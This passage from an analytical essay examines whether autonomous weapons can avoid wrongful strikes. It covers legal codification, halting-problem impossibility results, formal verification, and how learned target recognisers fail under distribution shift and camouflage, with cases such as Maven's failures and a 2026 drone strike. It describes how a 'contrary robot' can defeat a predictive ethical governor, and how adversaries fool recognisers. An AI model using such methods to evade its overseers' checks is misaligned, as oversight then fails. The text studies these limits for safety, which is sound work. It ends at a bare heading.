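Most laws fall between these extremes, and a soldier has to deal with many kinds at once. People do this without much thought. As a boy, Schieman knew that his mother's order to load the dishwasher was a different sort of thing from the rules of a game he had chosen to play. A programmer would have to represent that difference explicitly.

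Vague wording is another difficulty. A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires forces operating at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. Depending on how high a standard "reasonable" sets, the rule could be very strict or permit nearly anything. Schieman cites research suggesting that people judge what is reasonable by social norms and context, which differ between communities. Even when he tells his son not to hit people, he means something closer to "never hit anyone unless they are physically harming you", and he struggles to state the exceptions exactly.

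The remaining difficulty is that people must weigh rules together, which Schieman calls the global reasoning problem. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid soldiers "to kill or wound treacherously". Lawyers generally take this to prohibit assassination in wartime, as a US Army manual stated in 1956, but a reader would not guess that from the sentence alone. Rules can also conflict. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry a red cross or red crescent. In some campaigns against insurgents, soldiers' orders have allowed them to attack unmarked civilian vehicles, even ones that seemed to be collecting the wounded, because insurgents used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. The wording of the medical rule does not protect such a vehicle, though its purpose would seem to, so someone has to weigh the mission against the humanitarian aim.

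These difficulties affect the artillery drone less, because people did much of the legal reasoning before launch. The drone may attack only self-propelled artillery, so it will spare an unmarked lorry full of wounded men without making a legal judgement. In the condition about people within fifty metres, somebody has translated "reasonable precautions" into a number. This is a good way to keep vague words out of a weapon's software, and it works best when the mission is narrow.

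A distance set before launch stays fixed even if the scene changes. Fifty metres may be more than enough around a gun in an empty field but far too little if a fuel tanker has parked beside it. A commander can choose a different distance for each square, but cannot change it for a tanker that arrives after launch. Programmers could write a rule about tankers, but the drone would then need to recognise them.

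### Obeying the law without following it

Schieman considers the objection that a weapon may not need to understand the law at all. Commanders want machines that act lawfully, and they may not care whether a machine consults a rule to do so. He admits some sympathy for this objection and does not claim to have fully answered it.

His reply starts from the philosopher Paul Boghossian's distinction between following a rule and merely complying with it. Someone follows a rule only if they accept it and act in line with it because they accept it. A person who types with shoes on complies with an imaginary rule that typists must wear shoes, but does not follow it. The difference often matters in court, because courts consider what a defendant intended as well as what the defendant did.

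The practical half of Schieman's reply matters more for wrongful strikes. He thinks that a weapon trained on a large collection of lawful attacks, but never given the laws themselves, would learn something close to the ban on deliberately attacking civilians, but not the ban itself. It might learn not to attack civilians other things being equal, which is very different from never attacking them. Nobody could be confident which rule it had learned, because inspecting the trained software would not easily reveal it. He adds that such software does better on cases that resemble its training data than on new ones.

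The worry is sound, but writing the rule down removes only part of it. Suppose programmers give the drone an explicit, absolute ban on firing at civilians. The drone still has to decide who is a civilian, and it relies on a learned recogniser to do so. It can therefore still fire at a civilian whom the recogniser mislabels. An explicit rule does have the advantage over a learned one that testers can read it, so when something goes wrong they can find out whether the rule or the recogniser was at fault.

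### The case for automating the law

MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that the rule of law is meant to ensure that principles govern people impartially, but human judges and soldiers are biased, tired and weak-willed. A machine that applies the rules without these failings would bring the rule of law closer to its ideal. People would still write the program, but they could do it at leisure rather than under fire, with colleagues checking for mistakes and bias.

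He gives the example of a government that wants to help one side in a civil war but fears that its allies, after years of religious conflict, would use the weapons it gave them to take revenge. The government might do better to send autonomous weapons that it has programmed itself, which would help win the war without being used for revenge.

MacIntosh recognises that this may rest on too simple a picture of law. He distinguishes a rote conception, in which law consists of clear rules that officials apply literally, from a deliberation conception, in which the rules are ambiguous and people argue about what they mean and where they apply. Rote law is easier to automate, but he thinks people overestimate how hard it is to automate even law that requires deliberation, because law is less precise than its admirers suppose.

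MacIntosh imagines a machine judge that picks at random one of the interpretations the parties have put forward, then searches past cases for statements that imply the matching verdict. If it finds them, it presents them as its argument. If not, it tries another interpretation. MacIntosh suggests that people might have found the verdicts entirely acceptable if nobody had known about the random choice. He argues that machines can produce good enough law, partly because "good enough is all that law ever is".

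This fairly answers the demand that a code of rules never give a wrong result, since human law doesn't meet that standard either. MacIntosh also notes that no single official has to master all of morality. A corporal has to know only a corporal's job, and a weapon likewise needs only enough rules for its own task and setting. This considerably weakens the argument from codification, because even if nobody can write down all of moral judgement, somebody may be able to write down enough for a weapon to hunt artillery in one square for an hour.

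The machine judge is a less convincing model for a weapon. The parties' lawyers supply every interpretation it considers, and a higher court could correct a bad verdict. Nobody argues the harvester driver's side before the drone fires, and there is no appeal. MacIntosh himself says that understanding the law includes knowing that one should sometimes break it, and that a robot that obeyed blindly would lack that understanding.

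For the harvester case, his most useful argument is that perception is harder to automate than the supposedly higher skills of law and medicine, which are relatively easy once somebody has described the case. Software can suggest a diagnosis from a list of symptoms more easily than it can detect that a patient is in pain. He concludes that it would arguably be easier to build a machine general than a machine soldier. A general's program could collect platoon leaders' assessments of the risk to civilians and the importance of the target and then approve or refuse the mission, but a soldier has to recognise things in the world. Machine vision has improved a great deal since 2016, but in the artillery drone the written rules are still the easy part, and they depend on the recogniser's output.

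### A choice that no program can always get right

The computer scientists Englert, Siebert and Ziegler claim to have settled by mathematical proof whether rules can cover every situation. Their paper, *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014), builds up to this result through four dilemmas, all based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment about a runaway railway carriage.

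1. A trolley is rolling towards some children. You can switch it to another track, where it will hit workmen. Neither choice is right.
2. The trolley is heading safely for an abandoned track. A known villain stands by the switch, ready to send it towards the workmen, and you can stop her only by shooting her. In fact she is about to change her mind. There is a right choice, but it depends on a decision that she has not yet made.
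3. The villain is already pulling the lever, but the switch has rusted solid and will not move. Again you should not shoot, but you do not know about the rust.
4. The villain, who claims to have reformed, has written software to control the switch, and she hands over the complete code. A robot must keep her in custody if the software could ever send a trolley towards the workmen, and release her if it could not. The robot has all the information, and exactly one choice is right.

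Neither a person nor a machine could resolve the first three dilemmas. The harvester case resembles the third, because the drone lacked a fact that would have changed the answer. The fourth dilemma raises a new problem. Englert and colleagues prove that no program can decide correctly for every piece of software the villain might hand over, and they deliberately make no claim about whether a person could.

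The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s led to the result that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program *H* could. Then someone could write another program, *D*, that takes any program as its input and uses *H* to check whether that program would stop when given its own code. If *H* outputs yes, *D* runs forever, and if *H* outputs no, *D* stops. Now suppose *D* is given its own code. If *D* stops, *H* must have output no, and if *D* runs forever, *H* must have output yes. *H* is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

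Englert and colleagues then show that a robot which always judged the villain's software correctly could be used to solve the halting problem. For any program *B* and input *y*, one can write switch software that receives a signal of some length *n* and runs *B* on *y* for *n* steps. The software sends the trolley towards the workmen if *B* has stopped by then, and otherwise leaves the switch alone. Each run finishes quickly, but some signal will endanger the workmen if and only if *B* eventually stops on *y*. A robot that could always tell whether the software was safe could therefore always tell whether *B* stops on *y*, which no program can do.

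They also give a military version, in which terrorists have tampered with the software of some self-driving cars so that whole convoys crash. The army sends drones that land on suspicious vehicles, read the autopilot's code, and use deadly force if the code is malicious. No drone can judge every possible autopilot correctly.

The proof is valid, but it does not show that wrongful strikes are unavoidable, even in this scenario. A program that cannot always be right can still avoid one kind of error entirely. Suppose the drone tries the autopilot on one input after another in an exact simulation, and attacks only if it finds an input that makes the convoy crash. It will never attack a harmless convoy, because no input makes harmless software cause a crash. It will sometimes search for too long and miss a malicious one. The theorem rules out only a drone that makes neither kind of error. Rules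 of the form "do not fire unless" commonly involve this tradeoff, preventing wrongful strikes but missing some targets.

The theorem applies even less to the artillery drone, which never has to judge anybody's software. The drone has to tell a gun from a harvester, and the halting problem has no bearing on that. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the cases behind their result "might or might not be rare" and artificial. The theorem guarantees only that any method fails on some inputs, and they explain that even defining "most" programs is difficult when there are infinitely many. They still conclude that it would be best never to develop autonomous weapons, and they worry that governments will use the theorem as an excuse for unlawful killings.

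### A robot that does the opposite

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021) give a more general result, about checking the weapon itself, in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*. They conclude that an observer who can read a robot's program and watch it work cannot always tell whether it will keep to given rules of law or ethics. The result holds for every non-trivial rule, meaning roughly any rule that a robot could either keep or break.

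Their first theorem concerns robots with unlimited memory. Such a robot could behave lawfully while running an unrelated calculation in the background, a hundred steps at a time, and start to break the law if and only if the calculation finishes. An observer who could always certify robots correctly could therefore tell whether any calculation finishes, which would solve the halting problem.

The second theorem uses a different argument to cover real robots, which have limited memory. Suppose an observer has a module that always correctly predicts whether a robot's next act towards another robot will be lawful, and suppose the module is small enough to run on a robot. Then somebody can build a contrary robot that contains the module. Before acting, the contrary robot uses the module to predict whether a robot like itself will act lawfully in this situation. It then does the opposite of what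 the module predicts, so the module is wrong. The argument works for any deterministic module, whether or not it is a computer program.

The result depends on several assumptions. The module must cover every robot anyone could program, including ones built to defeat it, and a robot must be able to run or consult the module. There must also be situations in which the robot can act either lawfully or unlawfully. The acts in the formal model are messages in which one robot urges another to do something, such as turn left or right, though van Leeuwen and Wiedermann consider the framework quite general.

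They conclude that observers cannot rely on an "ethical governor" that always judges correctly whether robots interact ethically. This does not refute Arkin's governor, which shares the name. The contrary robot can defeat a governor that predicts its behavior because it receives the prediction before choosing its act. Arkin's governor instead waits until the control software has proposed a particular attack, then checks that attack against its lists and passes or blocks it. The control software has no further choice after that, so it cannot do the opposite of what the governor has approved. Checking a single proposal against a finite list of conditions is also an easy calculation that always ends.

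### What engineers can prove

Both impossibility results show that no single method works for every program anyone might write, but a proof may still exist for a particular program. For example, a program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 clearly stops, even though no general method can determine whether any given program will. Armed forces can accept only programs designed to be easy to prove things about. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann themselves recommend limiting which programs are allowed.

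The artillery drone's written rules are an easy case because they set only five conditions, on place, time, label, score and people nearby. Each condition either holds or does not, so there are 2^5 = 32 possible combinations, and the drone may fire in only one of them. An engineer can check all 32 by hand to prove that the rules never permit an attack when the drone's clock shows the hour is over.

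Real control software is far larger, and engineers need formal verification to check it. They write a specification, an exact statement of what the program must or must not do, and then prove mathematically that the program meets it for every input the specification covers. Another program checks each step of the proof. Englert and colleagues want to make this compulsory for autonomous weapons. Manufacturers would have to hand over the specification, the software and the proof, and fit each weapon with a tamper-resistant log like an aircraft's flight recorder.

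Proofs of this kind have often taken a lot of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. But engineers can leave themselves far less to prove by putting a weapon's firing rules in a small, separate program that alone can authorise an attack. For rules as short as the artillery drone's, the effort required is a poor reason to go without a proof.

Such proofs would remove one source of wrongful strikes. Suppose a coding mistake let the drone fire after its hour had run out, or swapped two coordinates and moved the square into a village. If the specification ruled out that behavior, the proof would fail, revealing the mistake before anyone launched the weapon. The rules could then cover every situation, in the sense that the drone would provably never fire outside its written conditions.

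But the proof covers only the code, not the world the code senses. It can establish that the drone fires only when its navigation system reports a position inside the square. If an enemy feeds the drone false satellite signals, the reported position may be wrong, and the drone will attack outside the square while still following its rules. The proof can also establish that the drone fires only when the recogniser outputs "self-propelled artillery", but the harvester strike is consistent with that.

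The next step would be to verify the recogniser too. The halting problem does not prevent this, because a typical frozen recogniser performs a fixed number of calculations on each image and then stops. Testing it on every possible image is feasible in principle but not in practice, because even a small grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits.

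Proof tools can sometimes check huge sets of inputs without trying each one, but they need a specification. Engineers can specify that tiny changes in brightness must not change the label, and they can prove that some recognisers meet this requirement. To prove that the label is correct, they would need an exact definition of a self-propelled gun in terms of pixel values. The drone needs a learned recogniser because no one has such a definition.

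## Why learned recognition fails on unfamiliar cases

People can recognise a self-propelled gun in a photograph but cannot define one in pixel values, so engineers train a recogniser on photographs that people have labelled. Its error rate in new terrain depends heavily on how closely that terrain resembles the training photographs.

### From labelled photographs to a firing threshold

Engineers building the artillery drone's recogniser would go through roughly these steps:

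1. They collect aerial images of self-propelled guns, tanks, lorries, tractors and other objects, and people label each image.
2. They divide the images into a training set, a tuning set and a test set.
3. They give the program arbitrary parameters and run it on the training images. For each image the program calculates a score for every label, and a formula called the loss measures how far those scores are from the correct answer. The training procedure works out whether raising each parameter slightly would increase or reduce the loss, then shifts the parameter a little in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this many thousands of times.
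4. They run the trained program on the tuning images and choose the score above which the drone may fire.
5. They freeze the program and run it on the test images, which played no part in the earlier steps.

The threshold in step 4 trades one kind of error for another. The table shows how this might work in the ten-kilometre square with its 10 guns and 990 other objects. (The percentages are invented, but the middle row matches the earlier example.)

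| Firing threshold | Guns detected | False-alarm rate | Expected correct strikes | Expected wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 4% | 9.9 | 39.6 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.99 | 70% | 0.2% | 7.0 | 2.0 |

No change to the threshold can both increase strikes on guns and reduce strikes on tractors, so someone has to decide how many missed guns to accept for each tractor spared. The test in step 5 can reveal that a threshold only suited the images used to tune it. But the tuning and test images normally come from the same collection, so a good test result is little evidence of how the system will handle objects missing from that collection.

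### What learning theory guarantees

Computer scientists have worked out conditions under which success on examples guarantees success on new cases. The best-known framework is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". Suppose the training procedure picks one rule from a finite set *H* of candidates, and the rule it picks labels all *m* training examples correctly. Then with probability at least 1 − *d*, the rule's error rate on new cases is below *e*, provided that

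*m* ≥ (1/*e*)(ln|*H*| + ln(1/*d*)).

Here |*H*| is the number of candidate rules and ln is the natural logarithm. In the proof, a rule is bad if its error rate is *e* or more. A bad rule labels one random example correctly with probability at most 1 − *e*, so it labels *m* independent examples correctly with probability at most (1 − *e*)^*m*, which is no more than exp(−*em*). There are at most |*H*| bad rules, so the chance that at least one of them labels all *m* examples correctly is at most |*H*| × exp(−*em*). Requiring this bound to be no more than *d* and solving for *m* gives the formula.

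Suppose each candidate rule takes 100 bits to write down, so that |*H*| = 2^100, and the engineers want an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Then ln|*H*| is about 69.3, ln(1/0.05) is about 3.0, and *m* must be at least 100 × 72.3, or about 7,230 examples, which is few for choosing among more than 10^30 rules.

Real recognisers have far more candidates. A small one with a million parameters of 16 bits each has 2^16,000,000 possible settings, so by the formula it would need about 1.1 billion examples. In practice, such programs often do well on new images from the same source after training on far fewer. Engineers therefore rely more on the test set than on the formula, but the formula makes their assumptions explicit.

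The most important assumption is that the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution the drone will meet in use, with the same mix of objects, viewing angles, seasons and weather. Seven thousand video frames of three guns on a firing range don't meet this assumption, because frames of the same gun are not independent of each other and a firing range has a different mix of objects and conditions from a farm where the drone might be used.

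The labels must also be correct. In *Learning robots and human responsibility*, Marino and Tamburrini (2006) call this assumption often unrealistic, and the history of the US military's Maven system supports their view. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, told The Wire China that the project first used volunteers from the armed services to label drone footage. Their labels were inconsistent, and some volunteers got so fed up that they wrote expletives on the images. According to Manson, labelling is still a problem, and a US intelligence agency now has a $700 million contract out for that work alone.

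Finally, the candidate rules must include one that gives the right answers, or comes very close. Marino and Tamburrini ask how anyone could check this for a program that learns to recognise tigers from pictures, since nobody can state the correct rule for comparison. Sometimes no correct rule exists. If an inflatable decoy and a real gun produce the same picture, no rule that uses only pictures can tell them apart.

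Without the assumption that one of the rules is perfect, a guarantee requires more examples. With the same 2^100 candidate rules, about 365,000 examples are enough to ensure, with 95% confidence, that every rule's error rate on new cases is within one percentage point of its error rate on the examples. But the new cases must still come from the same distribution as the examples.

Marino and Tamburrini connect this failure to the philosophical problem of induction, the problem of justifying inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones. A good test result supports a prediction only if the training and test examples represent what the machine will encounter, and they argue that justifying this assumption is as hard as justifying inductive inference in general. They give overfitting as a practical reason for doubt. A program overfits when it adopts a rule that fits its training examples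 but does worse on the full range of cases than another rule it could have adopted. In an experiment they cite, which used five tasks and noisy data, overfitting reduced one learning method's accuracy by 10 to 25% on most tasks.

The problem of induction affects soldiers and bridge engineers too, so it is not a special reason to distrust learning-based weapons. It is more useful for a commander to ask whether the square where the weapon will be used resembles, in that month, the places where engineers collected the training images than to seek a philosophical proof that the future will resemble the past. Aerial photographs of the square can help the commander make that comparison.

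Marino and Tamburrini also point out that the guarantee limits how often a program errs but does not rule out "particularly disastrous" errors, a more troubling problem for weapons. An error rate of 1% allows 100 wrong labels in 10,000 images. If the recogniser labels 100 tanks as guns, the errors may do little harm, since the tanks may be lawful targets. Labelling 100 school buses as guns would produce the same error rate but could lead to attacks on children.

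### When the place of use is different

Some learning theory does cover distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained and tested on and what it meets in use. A standard bound states that, for any rule in the candidate set,

error in use ≤ error in training conditions + divergence + residual.

The divergence measures how much rules that seemed alike in training can disagree in the place of use. Any two candidate rules disagree on some fraction of images from the training conditions and some fraction of images from the place of use. The divergence is the largest gap between those two fractions for any pair of rules. The residual is the lowest combined error rate that any single rule achieves across both settings.

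Suppose two candidate rules differ only on tracked harvesters, which one labels as guns and the other labels correctly. If the training images contain no tracked harvesters, both rules label every image the same way, so the data provide no basis for choosing the correct one. In August, 4% of the objects in the square are tracked harvesters, so the rules label 4% of objects differently and the divergence is at least 4%. If it is exactly 4%, and the training error and the residual are each 1%, the upper bound on the error rate is 6%.

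The residual is large when the correct label for the same object changes from place to place. A recogniser might learn to label a certain model of gun as hostile, then be used on a front where friendly troops have the same model. If the guns look identical from above, no single rule can label them correctly on both fronts. Engineers can estimate the divergence from unlabelled photographs of the new area, but to estimate the residual they need people who know what the photographs show.

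The bound is only a ceiling. A large divergence removes the guarantee of a low error rate, but the recogniser may still do well.

When non-targets are common, even a modest rise in the false-alarm rate adds many wrongful strikes. At a rate of 1%, the drones in the earlier example would be expected to make 9.5 correct strikes and 9.9 wrongful ones. If unfamiliar terrain raises the rate to 3% and the recogniser still detects 95% of the guns, the expected number of wrongful strikes rises to 29.7. About three in four strikes are then wrong, even though the recogniser still classifies 97% of non-targets correctly.

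Real shifts have been much larger. In a US Air Force experiment reported in 2021, a target recogniser did well on slanting views of one surface-to-surface missile. Testers then gave it data from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. His figure is a rough estimate, and because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, the result does not show which change lowered its accuracy.

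The obvious remedy is to collect more varied images, but this is harder for autonomous weapons than for self-driving cars, because developers can't photograph Chinese and Russian missile launchers from every side as easily as pedestrians and street lights. Researchers increasingly fill the gaps with artificial images generated from real ones, which helps only if the artificial images vary in the ways real scenes do.

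Maven's algorithms lost accuracy several times when conditions changed. Manson told The Wire China that they eventually became good enough in desert conditions, but fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the algorithms could not recognise tanks, including those with their turrets blown off, and failed on objects in snow. Detection scores dropped to between 10% and 30%. The scores began to recover after the team gathered satellite images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv and contractors retrained the algorithms.

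*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that by May 2022 an American army corps was frequently using Maven to pass possible targets to Ukraine, sometimes 70 in a day and once 267. The failure on Ukrainian terrain could therefore be corrected, but the correction took time and began only after the war had shown what was missing. Manson points out that an army hoping for an advantage in the opening days of a war cannot wait for its algorithms to adjust.

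Maven performed worse than human analysts in Pentagon figures from 2024, possibly because of the same weakness. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* notes that the system's training data emphasised deserts and that its success rate dropped elsewhere.

### High scores on unfamiliar objects

In the Air Force experiment, the program's 25% accuracy worried Simpson less than its estimate of its own reliability. He said it was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". The 90% came from the program's scores, though people sometimes repeat it as if testers had measured that accuracy.

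Many recognisers calculate scores in a way that easily gives wrong answers high scores. Suppose the drone's recogniser has only three labels, and it gives the image of the harvester raw numbers of 5 for "self-propelled artillery", 2 for "lorry" and 1 for "tractor". A common method turns each raw number *x* into exp(*x*), then divides by the total so that the scores add up to 1. Exp(5) is about 148.4, exp(2) about 7.4 and exp(1) about 2.7. The total is about 158.5, so "self-propelled artillery" gets a score of 148.4/158.5, or about 0.94.

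The classifier has no label for "harvester", so it divides the whole score among the other three labels. Lowering all three raw numbers by 10 would leave the scores unchanged, because the scores depend only on the differences between the raw numbers. A score of 0.94 therefore means that the image fits "self-propelled artillery" much better than "lorry" or "tractor", though it may fit none of them well.

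Engineers can make scores more meaningful by calibrating them, which means adjusting them until about 90% of the answers that score 0.9 are correct. They do this with labeled images, so the adjustment is reliable only for similar images. The rule that the drone may fire only above 0.9 can therefore fail over unfamiliar ground, where it is most needed.

A better approach is to add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs. One method measures how far the recogniser's internal values for a new image lie from those recorded for its training images. Another trains several recognisers separately and checks whether they disagree. If the image looks unfamiliar, the drone follows a written rule to hold its fire, whatever the recogniser's score.

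Suppose such a check catches 90% of the unfamiliar objects that would otherwise cause false alarms but also stops 5% of strikes on familiar ones. In the square with the 3% false-alarm rate, suppose that familiar objects cause 9.9 of the expected 29.7 wrongful strikes and unfamiliar objects cause the other 19.8. The check reduces the 19.8 to about 2.0 and the 9.9 to about 9.4, and it costs the drones about half a correct strike. The share of strikes that are wrong falls from about 76% to 56%, close to what it was on familiar terrain. (All these rates are invented.)

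The check works better on some kinds of unfamiliar cases than on others. It has a good chance of detecting a switch from oblique to vertical images, because that changes almost everything in the picture. The harvester is harder to detect. The recogniser gave it a high score because its picture resembled pictures of guns, and a check that measures resemblance to the training images may pass it for the same reason. Engineers can make the check stricter, but it will then stop more strikes on real guns that look slightly unusual.

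### Why nobody can list the mistakes in advance

Before anyone uses the drone, testers can read its written firing rules and look for mistakes. Ideally they would check the recogniser's rule the same way, but the recogniser is a long calculation with perhaps millions of parameters. Such software is opaque, meaning that nobody can turn it into a complete list of conditions such as "has tracks".

Testers can still cover the harvester's unloading pipe in the image and run the recogniser again. If the score fell from 0.94 to 0.2, they would know that the pipe mattered. But they need a picture of a harvester for this, so someone must already have thought of harvesters or struck one.

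The opacity of learned systems hides errors more than it causes them. A weapon following a readable rule, such as "fire at anything with tracks and a tube more than three metres long", would also have struck the harvester, but a farmer who read the rule might have pointed out that harvesters fit the description.

In October 2020, an executive of a military sensor company demonstrated software that he said could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the same video, Popular Science reports, the software marked a person walking in a car park and a tree as identical targets. Soldiers can watch for such an error if testing has revealed it, the magazine points out. If no test had shown an infrared sensor mistaking a cluster of hot radiators for people, soldiers might have no reason to doubt the system until after the shooting.

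One misread scene can cause several errors at once. *Algorithmic fog of war* points out that the same perception software may handle both navigation and target recognition. A drone that misreads the landscape could then fly to the wrong place and mislabel what it finds there, so its designers should not treat the two errors as independent.

### Enemies can choose the unfamiliar case

An average error rate holds only if nobody selects scenes to cause errors, and in war the enemy has strong reason to do so. A recogniser that errs on one image in a thousand may err every time if an opponent discovers what the misread images have in common and reproduces it.

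Popular Science describes an experiment in which a paper label reading "iPod", stuck to an apple, made a recogniser classify the apple as an iPod. Few people would be fooled by the label, so common sense is a poor guide to which disguises will work on a machine. Deceiving a machine can also mislead the people who rely on it. In a report on data problems in autonomous military systems for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Arthur Holland Michel gives the example of a surveillance drone that, because of false data, reports that very few civilians are in an area. Soldiers who act on the drone's report may have no time to check it.

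Camouflage seems to be the main obstacle to automatic targeting in Ukraine. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that makes drones for the front line, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because of camouflage, in an article that Air Force Times carried in 2026. He thinks it works well in large offensives against targets that aren't hidden.

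Camouflage that hides guns can also lead to wrongful strikes. A commander whose drones keep missing guns will be tempted to lower the firing threshold. In the table above, lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 quadruples the false alarms. If the enemy disguises guns as farm machinery, engineers may also retrain the recogniser to flag farm machinery more readily, which would put farmers in more danger.

Designers can make a weapon harder to fool by adding some randomness to its behaviour. *Algorithmic fog of war* notes that this also makes the weapon less predictable, including to its users.

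### Recognition in recent wars

Maven's early results show that unfamiliar terrain is only part of the problem. The project sent algorithms to Somalia in late 2017, and *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that their developers had trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country. More than half of their detections were still wrong, according to Kraus, though during one raid an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

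A correct detection can also lead to a wrongful strike. Shabibi describes the 2019 American raid on the Syrian compound of the Islamic State's leader, during which Maven detected a vehicle that people had overlooked. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the arm of a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers going home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. If he is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle but people drew the wrong conclusion about who was inside, and an accuracy test would have counted the detection as a success.

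Recognition has proved harder to run on the weapon itself than on servers at a headquarters. In a March 2026 podcast interview, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson reports that automatic target recognition had "not been successful" on the American drones she investigated. Developers had adapted Maven's algorithms to run on drones and fed them large amounts of data on Chinese vessels. The algorithms sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, but suppliers delivered software late and engineers struggled to fit it to many types of drone. Manson told The Wire China that a drop of sea spray could interrupt tracking on drone boats with a single camera.

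Companies report better results. The president of the American firm Shield AI said that munitions using its software hit their targets at least 75% of the time in real conflicts, according to Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*. This is a manufacturer's figure, and it measures how often munitions hit, not how well the software recognizes targets. A munition can miss because of jamming or a mechanical fault, and it can hit a target that a person chose. Like the NATO figures for Yugoslavia, the figure also can't be used to estimate the false-alarm rate.

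In September, McAuliffe (2026) reported in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that Russia and Ukraine both use drones with AI that recognises targets and guides the drones to them. Fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but McAuliffe thought hundreds or thousands could plausibly be operating within a few years. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it left the final decision to strike to a human operator.

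On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), citing the New York Times, describes these as the first civilian deaths from such a drone that Ukraine has documented. Al-Monitor's report that experts had not confirmed any use of a fully autonomous weapon directly against people may now be out of date, depending on what the drone was targeting.

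The deaths alone do not prove that the recogniser made an error. It may have mistaken a civilian vehicle for a military one, or correctly identified the kind of object that people had programmed it to attack. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that investigators recovered the drone's computer with its object-recognition code unencrypted and readable. If the trained parameters also survived, investigators could run the recogniser on pictures of the petrol station and use the labels it produces to help determine which happened.

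### What developers say about reliability

The US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that "frontier AI systems", the most advanced general-purpose models, "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Anthropic repeated in a later statement that using them in this way would endanger American soldiers and civilians.

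Amodei did not oppose such weapons in principle. He wrote that they might prove critical for national defence and that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make them more reliable, an offer the department had not accepted. According to Kraus, other companies, including Google, were more willing to agree to the department's terms. Manson told The Wire China that many developers of language models had entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms.

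Anthropic took a commercial risk by refusing, since the department was threatening to remove the company's models from military systems, so the statement is hard to dismiss as advertising. But Amodei gave no error rates, and he was writing about the general-purpose models of February 2026. The artillery drone's recogniser is a much narrower program that only has to tell guns from other objects. It could be accurate enough for one task in one place even if general-purpose models are too unreliable to run a weapon. To show that it is, its makers would need to measure its false alarms on terrain not used in its training.

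## Whether adapting the means to a fixed goal makes errors uncontrollable

The argument's fifth premise is that when a weapon adapts its means to a fixed goal, no one can control its errors. Even a recogniser with few false alarms on new terrain would not refute this, because it only labels objects in the camera's images. The premise is about what the weapon does next, when people have set its goal and left the method to its software.

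### What stays fixed and what can change

The artillery drone's goal is to destroy self-propelled guns inside the square within the hour. Five things could vary while that goal stays the same:

1. The route, for instance whether the drone searches the woods or the fields first.
2. The timing, such as attacking at once or waiting for smoke to clear.
3. The choice of target, meaning which of the ten guns it attacks.
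4. The tactics, such as diving from above or approaching low from behind.
5. The software's own parameters.

The artillery drone's software is frozen, so it can vary everything on this list except its parameters. Changing those would be in-mission learning.

Some philosophers use "autonomy" to mean choosing one's own ends, which a weapon that only adapts its means to a fixed goal does not do. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) ties moral autonomy to the ability to choose the principles and goals one lives by, and says that these weapons "inherit their goals from us". Leveringhaus (2013), in *Much Ado About Killer Robots*, says they have only operational autonomy, meaning they can carry out a task without an operator's help. On this view, a machine would be a moral agent only if people were justified in praising or blaming it, and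 they are not justified in blaming a device that engineers built for a task. *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) likewise describes such weapons as executing targeting decisions that their programmers made. The fifth premise requires only that users cannot foresee the weapon's methods, not that the weapon has aims of its own.

In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) distinguishes the programmer's "macro-choice", such as to attack enemy tanks, from the machine's "micro-choice" of which tank to attack. People know what kind of target the weapon will attack but can hardly predict which one, where or when. Leveringhaus compares this to firing a mortar at enemy positions, where nobody knows beforehand which soldier will die. The comparison holds as long as everything the weapon might pick is a lawful target. But the drone picks from the objects its recogniser labels as guns,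 which include the harvester.

Removing a weapon's freedom to adapt would not make it safe either. War on the Rocks' *Secret Agent Man* argues that a simple program that acts regardless of its surroundings would be just as undesirable as a complex one that behaves erratically. A drone that flew to a gun's last known position and exploded there would be predictable, but if the gun had moved, the drone would kill anyone who had since arrived.

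### How a goal becomes a firing threshold

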